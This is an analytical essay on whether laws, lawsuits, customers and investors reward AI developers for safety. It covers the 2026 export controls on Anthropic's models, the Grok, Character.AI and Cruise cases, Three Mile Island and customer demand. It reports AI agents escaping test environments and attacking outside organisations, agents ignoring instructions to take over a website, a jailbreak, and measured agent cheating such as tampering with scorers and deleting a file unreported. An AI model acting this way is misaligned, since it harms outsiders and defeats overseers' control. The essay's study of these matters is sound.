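An event study estimates what a piece of news cost or earned a company by comparing its share price with the price expected without the news. If the whole market falls by 1% on the day of a new law and an AI company that normally moves with the market falls by 4%, the study attributes the other 3 percentage points to the law. The method needs surprising news, a clear date and no other important news at the same time.

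Frontier developers have rarely met these conditions. OpenAI has no public share price, Anthropic has had one only since November 19, and Google DeepMind is one part of a much larger company. Legislators also debate bills for months, so investors have usually reacted before the final vote.

In spring 2023, Italy's privacy regulator suddenly forced OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni, 2025) compared Italian companies whose work was more and less exposed to generative AI. During the ban, the more exposed companies' shares returned about 9% less. This measures the harm to AI's users rather than its makers, and it seems too large for the temporary loss of a tool that most companies had barely started to use. Investors may have feared that stricter rules would follow, or other news that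 month may have affected the same companies.

The sell-off of November 5, 2026 is even harder to interpret. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% that day and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The Democrats had won the midterm elections two days earlier, and someone who thinks politics is the greatest threat to AI companies could blame that result.

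Reuters listed several causes in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Investors worried about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would ever pay off. They also worried that the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. An event study can't separate the effects of these fears, because they all hit the same companies at once.

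The timing counts slightly against the political explanation, since investors who feared the result had all of November 4 to sell. Even if that explanation is right, it concerns permits, power and land. A county that refuses a data centre can hurt Nvidia's sales without making any model safer or slowing any safety test. The sell-off is therefore very weak evidence of what rules like the RAISE Act cost.

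### The export controls on Anthropic

The harshest action an American government has taken against a frontier model in 2026 relied on power over exports rather than an AI law. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department used that power to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that other developers would now have to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

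Anthropic said the order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards (MLex, 2026). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix it.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return the next day with a new filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked the jailbreak more than 99% of the time. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, at first only for American organisations.

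The shutdown had no visible effect on Anthropic's total sales. The company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026). But revenue could have risen despite lost sales, so these figures don't show what the company would have earned without the order.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, passes on billing data from Ramp, a company that issues business credit cards. In July, Fable 5 accounted for 8% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models. If the model would have had the same share in June, and Anthropic was earning about $150 million a day, a rough estimate is that 18 days without it put $220 million of sales at risk, or about 2% of second-quarter revenue.

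Many customers presumably switched to Anthropic's older models, which would make the real loss smaller. But the ban may have put some customers off Fable 5 even after it returned, which would make 8% too low. Doubling the share gives $440 million, still under 4% of the quarter's revenue.

Anthropic's growth did slow after the ban. Revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, then rose by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz suggests other reasons for the slowdown, including users' dislike of several Claude models, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data, a strong rival from OpenAI and a seasonal dip in use. The revenue figures cannot separate the effects of these from any lasting damage done by the government.

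The Claude Fable ban did more to raise Anthropic's risk of a very bad outcome than to change its expected revenue. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared one forecaster's predictions from before the ban with ones from June 18. The central forecast for Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. But the chance that the company would go public by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low-end estimate of its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the ban, the low-end estimate recovered to about $720 billion.

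Anthropic went public in November, earlier and at a much higher value than this forecaster had expected. The fears about its share sale did not come true, though they might have if the order had lasted six months instead of eighteen days. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that the episode could make rivals more hesitant to release models and drive foreign customers away. The order ended too soon to test either prediction.

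Even so, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that this could seriously damage the company's reputation whatever the final outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). In the same filing, the company links possible "material revenue losses" to an earlier dispute with the Pentagon, not to the export controls.

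An administration that opposes heavy regulation of AI issued the order, which shut down Anthropic's best product with almost no notice. This weakens the argument that a company is safest when Congress passes no AI law. Under SB 53, a developer at least knows in advance what it must publish, when it must report an incident and the penalties for not complying. A federal law with a defined procedure for blocking models might cost Anthropic more in an ordinary year but make a sudden shutdown less likely. That benefit would depend on the law also limiting the government's other powers. If it only added a new way to block models, the Commerce Department could use export controls again.

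## Whether AI incidents have led to regulation

The business case for self-restraint depends on the prediction that a serious incident will bring strict rules and that those rules will cost the whole industry money. Four incidents are well enough documented to test this. The relevant facts for each are how officials responded, how long they took, what the incident cost the company and whether its rivals suffered too.

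### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In September, allegations became public that thousands of OpenAI's agents had ignored their instructions and taken control of a German website in May (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026).

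The European Commission first responded by requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had sent the requests by mid-October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies.

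About three months passed between the first disclosure and the formal questions. The incidents have not led to a new European rule. The AI Act was already law, and the Commission's power to enforce it against these companies began on August 2, a date legislators had set in 2024. The incidents gave the Commission an early opportunity to use that power.

The Act may not apply here because it exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the breaches happened. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers dispute that the Act extends that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If the lawyers are right, a developer could face less legal risk from a dangerous test than from a faulty product, even when the test harms outsiders.

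No American authority has announced a penalty against either company for these breaches. California's SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control mainly when it kills or injures someone, so the law may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody. Yet in June the Commerce Department had taken only three days to restrict Anthropic's best models over a reported jailbreak. The size of the harm doesn't explain the difference, because the cases that brought no penalty involved actual break-ins against outsiders.

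The incidents changed the American debate. In September four leading companies endorsed a possible pause in AI development, and global markets dipped the following Monday. But Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that the companies' critics soon ended any hope of quick action. Some officials and business leaders feared that new rules would give the frontier developers too much power. This counts against the chain argument, in which distrust of AI companies leads to strict laws. Here distrust helped to delay such laws because the companies themselves were asking for them.

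The incidents have cost the companies little so far. Anthropic went public four months after the disclosures at one of the highest valuations in history. The maximum European fine would be about $2 billion at its current revenue. Bot Mutiny lists a lawsuit connected with the Hugging Face breach. The reported requests for information went only to the two companies involved, so their rivals have incurred no direct costs.

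### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into the social network X, to generate thousands of nude images of real people, including minors. After an international outcry, X blocked Grok from "undressing" real people. On December 2 the European Union began to ban AI systems that make such images without the person's consent. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) mentions the Grok incident alongside the ban, but that doesn't establish that the incident led to the ban.

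The order of events suggests that the Grok scandal influenced the EU's ban on these "nudifier" tools. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include the ban. Parliament and the member states added it after the scandal. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records Parliament's approval in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the member states' final approval on June 29. Six months from scandal to final vote is very fast for European legislation. A German report on the final vote, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Verbot für sexualisierte Deepfake-KI bekommt grünes Licht* (2026), opened with the bikini images on X as an example of the harm.

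But the problem was older than Grok. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes an ordinary nudifier site that requires only an email address and gives new users their first few pictures free. In October the president of the European Parliament said that deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 of its members, most of them women, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). Michael McNamara, an Irish member, also pushed for the ban and steered the package through Parliament, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

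The Grok scandal probably influenced when the ban came more than whether it came. Legislators were already discussing a bill, the harm was known, and victims could speak for themselves. Without the bill, the same scandal might have led to a proposal in 2027 and a law some years later.

The ban applies to every provider, including those that had nothing to do with the scandal. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that a provider may not sell an AI system in the EU without adequate safeguards against such images. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. Still, a company whose image model already blocks these requests has little left to do, and the heaviest burden falls on sites that exist to make the images.

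Enforcement is also uncertain. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

The package that contained the ban also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which apply to far more businesses than the ban does. European AI regulation therefore became stricter on one point after the scandal, but its total cost to companies probably fell, at least for the next year.

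### Character.AI

Character.AI let people create chatbot characters and talk or role-play with them. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a sexual and romantic relationship with one of these characters. His mother sued that October, and other families followed. The company settled the cases in 2026 for an undisclosed sum, according to Dupré (2026) in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*.

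New rules took longer than the lawsuits. In October 2025, about twenty months after Setzer's death, California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots for which his mother had campaigned. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, and it allows injured users to sue. By then, other companies besides Character.AI were under suspicion. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer-protection agency, demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, about how their chatbots affect children.

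Of the four cases, the Character.AI case is the best example of shared reputation. But several of Character.AI's rivals sold similar products to teenagers, and OpenAI was also sued over a user's death. The new law was a response to the product and its risks as much as to one company's reputation.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing, the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

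The accounts suggest that Character.AI's high costs would have been enough to sink it even without its legal problems. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration. In the first eight months of 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it would have lost more than $4 million even in a month with record revenue and no legal bills. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company conceded its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

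The legal trouble may have harmed the company beyond the legal bills. A company that loses money every month needs investors, and few investors want to fund a business that faces an unknown number of lawsuits. Many employees also quit because they doubted the company would survive. The documents don't show how much of this doubt came from the lawsuits and how much from the losses.

Character.ai's assets sold for little at a bankruptcy auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that the winning bidder, a new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered over $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, and that Disney offered $20 million, mainly for a licence to Character.ai's technology. The larger bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for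 $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). A court hearing on both sales was due on December 7 and 8.

The two bids together come to about 5% of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023, but the scandal did not cause all of the difference. In August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal to license the company's technology and hire its founders, so much of what investors had valued was already gone.

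State officials also affected the terms of the sale. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address the company's outstanding safety and privacy problems, as Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports. Later, 42 of them moved to block the transfer of users' data. They estimated that 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts belonged to minors, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The final deal excludes accounts of users under 18.

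People harmed by a bankrupt company are also unlikely to recover much by suing it, a problem Trout calls "judgment-proofness". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company filed with more than $50 million of debt. The two bids would bring in roughly that amount, and a family that sued now would have to compete with the other creditors for it.

### Cruise's robotaxi accident

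On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi also hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had failed to point out the dragging.

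Two days after the suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. It later paid fines of $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency, $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016.

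The fines came to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of what General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more, although General Motors said it left the robotaxi business because of the time and money needed to expand and because the market had become more competitive. Those reasons are believable, since Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023. But competition had increased partly because Cruise spent most of the following year off the road while Waymo, its main rival, kept driving.

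The accident did no visible harm to Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand its paid service to Los Angeles. Officials could distinguish between the two companies because each had its own permit and had to report its crashes and mileage. Similarly, eight days after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the state's governor suspended Uber's testing but not its competitors'.

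California passed a law in 2024 that lets police issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic rules. The law is hard to credit to the accident alone, since San Francisco's fire department had complained for months about robotaxis blocking its engines.

Cruise's treatment also suggests that officials punish concealment. The department objected to what Cruise had told it as well as to how the car had behaved. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own breaches and have so far faced only questions. Two outcomes under different laws are only weak evidence that companies fare better when they disclose their accidents.

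| Incident | Official response | Time to response | Cost to the company | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, 2026 | EU requests for information; investigations possible; no US penalty | About 3 months from disclosure to the requests | Small so far; EU fine of up to 3% of revenue possible | None directly |
| Grok images, early 2026 | EU ban on nudifiers | Under 6 months to final approval, 11 to taking effect | No penalty under the ban, which came later | Ban covers all providers, but careful ones have little to change |
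| Character.AI, Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024 | Lawsuits; California law on companion chatbots; federal inquiry | 8 months to his mother's lawsuit, about 20 to the law | Undisclosed settlements; contributed to bankruptcy | Law and inquiry covered rivals too |
| Cruise, 2023 | Suspended permits; fines | 22 days | $2.1 million in fines; contributed to the closure of a $10 billion project | Waymo kept its permits and expanded |

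### Laws without a disaster, and harm without a law

Some of the most important AI laws did not follow an accident. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. In between, experts he had appointed studied the risks and recommended more disclosure. The bill's supporters mainly cited harms that AI might cause in the future. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Legislators added most of the act's rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's success, alarmed by how well it worked.

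These laws weaken the business case for restraint, because if legislators act on forecasts and demonstrations of ability, a perfectly careful company may face the same law as a reckless one. However, both laws are milder than their strongest supporters wanted, and a disaster could have made them stricter.

The votes on data centres are an even weaker example of AI incidents leading to regulation. On November 3, 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

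Longer safety testing would not have lowered electricity bills. To prevent these votes, an AI company would have had to pay for power lines, use less water or build elsewhere. Some voters may also have been voting out of a general dislike of AI, since a data centre was the only part of the industry they could vote on. If so, incidents elsewhere could have reduced support for the companies. But we can't tell that motive apart from the local complaints using the results alone, and the local complaints are enough to explain the results.

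Some serious incidents have led to no new rule. In 2025, Chinese state-backed hackers used Claude against roughly thirty organisations, which prompted questions in Congress but no statute. No statute followed when Replit's agent deleted a customer's database, either. The most drastic American intervention of 2026, the order that took Fable 5 offline, was a response to a reported weakness in the model's safeguards rather than a disaster.

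These cases partly support the idea that harm leads to legislation. Among the recent AI incidents, the two that led to new statutes involved sexual images and the deaths of teenagers. These harms are easy to understand, the victims or their parents could campaign in public, and legislators could write narrow rules against them. When AI agents or hackers break into an organisation, the victims are companies and agencies that often prefer to say little, and the remedy is much harder to write into a statute. This fits the model by Maxwell and colleagues, in which a law becomes likely when the people who want it can organise easily.

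How quickly an AI risk would lead to a new law is a poor guide to how much physical danger it poses. A company that ranked its risks by how quickly they would lead to new laws would put sexual images and teenagers' safety far ahead of agents that escape from tests, while most people who worry about catastrophe would rank them in the opposite order.

### Three Mile Island

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they can't show what effect one would have. People who expect a catastrophe to cause an industry-wide backlash usually point to Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On March 28, 1979, one of its reactors lost cooling water, and part of the core melted. Operators had misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have prevented the damage. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

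The response still affected every nuclear plant in the country. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. It then required changes to operators' training, control rooms, instruments, emergency cooling and evacuation plans. It also stationed more inspectors at the plants, and the industry set up its own inspection body.

The owner of the damaged reactor also paid heavily. The clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, and a second, undamaged reactor on the site stayed shut until 1985. *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (Hill and Schneeweis, 1983) found that other electricity companies' shares fell after the accident, especially those of companies with nuclear plants.

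The effect on construction costs is harder to isolate. Companies were building more than 40 reactors at the time of the accident that they later finished. These cost over 250% more than originally estimated, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008). Redesigning a half-built reactor to meet new rules is expensive, and so is paying interest during the delay.

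But reactors had been going over budget for years before the Three Mile Island accident. Those begun in 1966 and 1967, most of which were running well before the accident, cost about twice their estimates. Regulators had also been adding requirements throughout the 1970s, including some after a fire at an Alabama plant in 1975. The accident probably made an existing problem worse, but the figures don't show by how much.

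The evidence on orders is clearer, and it counts against the popular account because new orders had almost stopped before the accident. American power companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had grown far more slowly than expected after the oil crisis, and high interest rates made large, slow projects hard to finance.

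The accident may still have prevented a recovery. For almost thirty years, American companies placed no orders that led to a working reactor, and stricter rules and public fear could both have contributed. France, which had a state-owned power company and few fossil fuels of its own, went on building reactors through the 1980s. The effect of an accident this size therefore depends on whether the government and the buyers still want the product.

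When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the nuclear industry was already losing customers, whereas demand for AI was growing quickly in 2026. A comparable AI accident might therefore do less lasting damage to sales. On the other hand, an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts would find it very hard to survive a one-year halt in new licences. Three Mile Island is one old case from a different technology, so it can't show which effect would be stronger.

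### Who has paid, and how

In the recent cases, the company that caused the harm usually bore most of the consequences. New statutes applied to its rivals too, but they were narrow, and a rival that already took the required precaution had little to change. Three Mile Island affected the whole nuclear industry, perhaps because all reactors share certain dangers and the regulator could order changes to every one of them. The most plausible pattern is that ordinary accidents hurt the company responsible while a catastrophe hurts the whole industry, but the evidence about catastrophes comes mainly from this one case.

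Companies that caused accidents have mostly suffered the consequences themselves, which weakens the free-rider objection. The recent record makes a stronger case that restraint is in a company's own interest than the chain argument does, but the mechanism is different. A company has more reason to worry about its own permit, lawsuits and investors than about a law that binds the whole industry.

Lawsuits and lost permits have also cost AI companies more than new AI safety laws so far. The suspension of Cruise's permits hurt the company far more than its fines did, and Character.AI named litigation among the causes of its bankruptcy. No AI company in these cases has reported a comparable loss from a new AI safety law, but these laws are very recent, and one large European fine would change the comparison.

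Permits and lawsuits can also depend on legislation. California could suspend Cruise's permits because a 2012 state law had put the Department of Motor Vehicles in charge of driverless cars. SB 243 gives injured users a right to sue that they might otherwise have had to argue for in court. Frontier developers need no permit to release a model in the United States, so officials have no permit to suspend. To restrict OpenAI the way California restricted Cruise, they would have to use a power meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

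The two companies that collapsed were also losing money before officials acted. Legal trouble can put a company out of business if it depends on its next funding round, but it is much less dangerous to one with Anthropic's cash. In the hypothetical example of five AI companies, an early release was unprofitable only if an incident would cost the company more than $16 billion. Cruise was the most expensive of these failures, and General Motors had spent a little over $10 billion on it in eight years, most of it before the accident. None of the recent incidents has yet cost an AI company enough to make an early release unprofitable by that calculation.

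## Whether customers, investors and insurers reward safety

New laws and fines have cost AI companies little so far, but customers can switch to a safer model, investors can pay less for a reckless company's shares, and insurers can refuse to cover its risks. If they did so reliably, developers would have a reason to be careful whatever lawmakers did.

### What business customers choose

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat. An agent cheats if it tampers with the system that scores its work, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another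 team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in this test and averages each one's score over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

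If businesses paid for safety, these scores should roughly match sales. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* how companies divided their spending on access to language models.

| Developer | Model tested in 2026 | Runs with cheating | Share of business spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 27% |
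| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 21% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Part of the remaining 12% |

The match between spending and test results is loose and proves almost nothing. The spending figures are a year older than the tests and concern earlier models, and Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic. One model's score also doesn't represent all of a developer's models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon.

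Better data on the same four companies wouldn't help much. Suppose that sales depend on three things:

sales = a + b × safety + c × quality + d × price

This equation has four unknowns, a to d, so with only four companies, some set of values will normally fit any sales figures exactly. A researcher might find that b is positive but would have no data left to check it. More companies would help only if some sold safe but mediocre models, or excellent but unsafe ones.

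Anthropic's lead has many other possible explanations. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes it largely to the company's early focus on business customers. OpenAI's experience also counts against a simple link between safety and commercial success. Astra had the best score, yet Forlini described its debut as disappointing and OpenAI's revenue as flat. However, the stagnation began before Astra came out.

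Customers also benefit from a low cheating rate because an agent that fakes a result hasn't done the job. Suppose a business spends $50 finding and repairing each cheated task, and agents cheat as often in its work as they did in Gray Swan's scenarios. Cheating would then cost it an average of $0.40 per task with Astra, $2.05 with Fable, $4 with Neon and $25.45 with Grok. On that basis, the business should pay up to $1.65 more per task for Astra than for Fable. But if Fable saved a $60-an-hour employee five more minutes per task than Astra did, the time saved would be worth $5, and the business should choose Fable. At these rates, cheating gives buyers a strong reason to avoid the worst model but only a weak reason to prefer one of the best models over another.

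Customers notice when AI systems misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts and that a language model sorted. About 79% caused no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% caused severe harm. People who post complaints aren't a random sample of users, and nobody knows how many runs go smoothly for each one that draws a complaint. Still, a customer whose agent mostly causes small nuisances may well put up with them.

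For *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers. Security and safety was the most common reason they gave for moving to a new model, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. This is decent support for the claim that customers reward safety, but "security and safety" includes protecting the buyer's own data, and buyers can name a reason in a survey without acting on it. When Menlo surveyed technical leaders in mid-2025, only 11% had switched suppliers in the past year, and Menlo concluded that businesses changed models to get better performance.

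Researchers could separate the motives by offering buyers the same model at several combinations of price and cheating rate. If half of the buyers would pay an extra dollar per million tokens to cut the cheating rate from 8% to 4%, the typical buyer values the improvement at about a dollar.

Even that experiment would measure only demand for product safety. Gray Swan also tests how easily people can get help with biological weapons. A single attempt got past the safeguards 2.9% of the time with Astra and 6.2% with Neon. An ordinary business would not noticeably benefit from the difference. A business that chose Astra for its reliable agents would also have got the better biological safeguards, but two models are too few to show that reliable agents and better biological safeguards usually go together.

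### A safeguard that customers disliked

Data retention comes closer to testing whether customers reward safety, because Anthropic imposed a safeguard on business customers and then changed it. Some businesses had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* ended that arrangement for its most capable models. From June 9, 2026, the company kept both for 30 days on every platform to look for misuse.

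Banks and hospitals have good reasons not to leave confidential text with a supplier. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic discusses Fable's retention problem in its prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company also warns there that delaying or restricting a release for more testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relations.

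Less than three months later, Anthropic announced a replacement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls and still allows checks for misuse. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. The system entered public testing in late November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

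For nearly three months, Anthropic let some customers go without a safeguard that it had described as part of deploying these models responsibly. The monitoring could also help customers, because criminals had stolen some business customers' login details, and Anthropic said such thefts are hard to detect without watching for unusual traffic. Many customers evidently cared more about confidentiality than about this protection.

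Defenders of the market can fairly point out that the pressure led to a better design, which may protect outsiders about as well and annoy customers less. But the pressure also created a gap, and outsiders had no say in whether Anthropic should accept one. Nobody can tell from the sales figures how much business Anthropic lost because of the original rule, since Fable was also expensive and the government had forced it offline for 18 days in June.

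Warnings about danger can also attract customers. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for the cynics who call such warnings marketing. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for public release, and two months later it released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails. A buyer who hears that a model is too dangerous to sell learns that it is very powerful. If that buyer later signs up for Fable, the sale may look like a reward for caution even though the buyer wanted a powerful model.

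### The Pentagon as a customer

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and officials argued that the law, rather than a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use a tool.

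In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to drop the limits. Amodei refused. President Trump then announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a "supply-chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Officials have rarely used that label against an American company. *AI, at a Crossroads*, an essay on Substack, notes that the Pentagon also banned its contractors from using Claude. Within hours of Anthropic's final refusal, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

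Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

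The lost contract was small relative to Anthropic's revenue. It was worth at most $200 million, which, even if the department had spent it all in one year, was about 1.4% of the company's annualized revenue in February. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts that revenue at roughly $14 billion. By the end of May, annualized revenue had reached $47 billion, although the Pentagon had ended its contracts with the company.

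This growth doesn't show that the refusal was good for business. Demand for coding agents was rising fast, and Anthropic would probably have grown quickly either way. It was also short of computing capacity. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that such a shortage forces the company to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer capacity elsewhere. A developer with customers waiting can sell them the capacity that a lost client would have used, so refusing the client costs it little. The same refusal would cost much more in a year of weak demand, when the developer would have to pay for idle machines.

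Other customers' reactions could cost Anthropic more than losing the contract. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A defence contractor that can't use Claude on military work may prefer to use another supplier for all its work.

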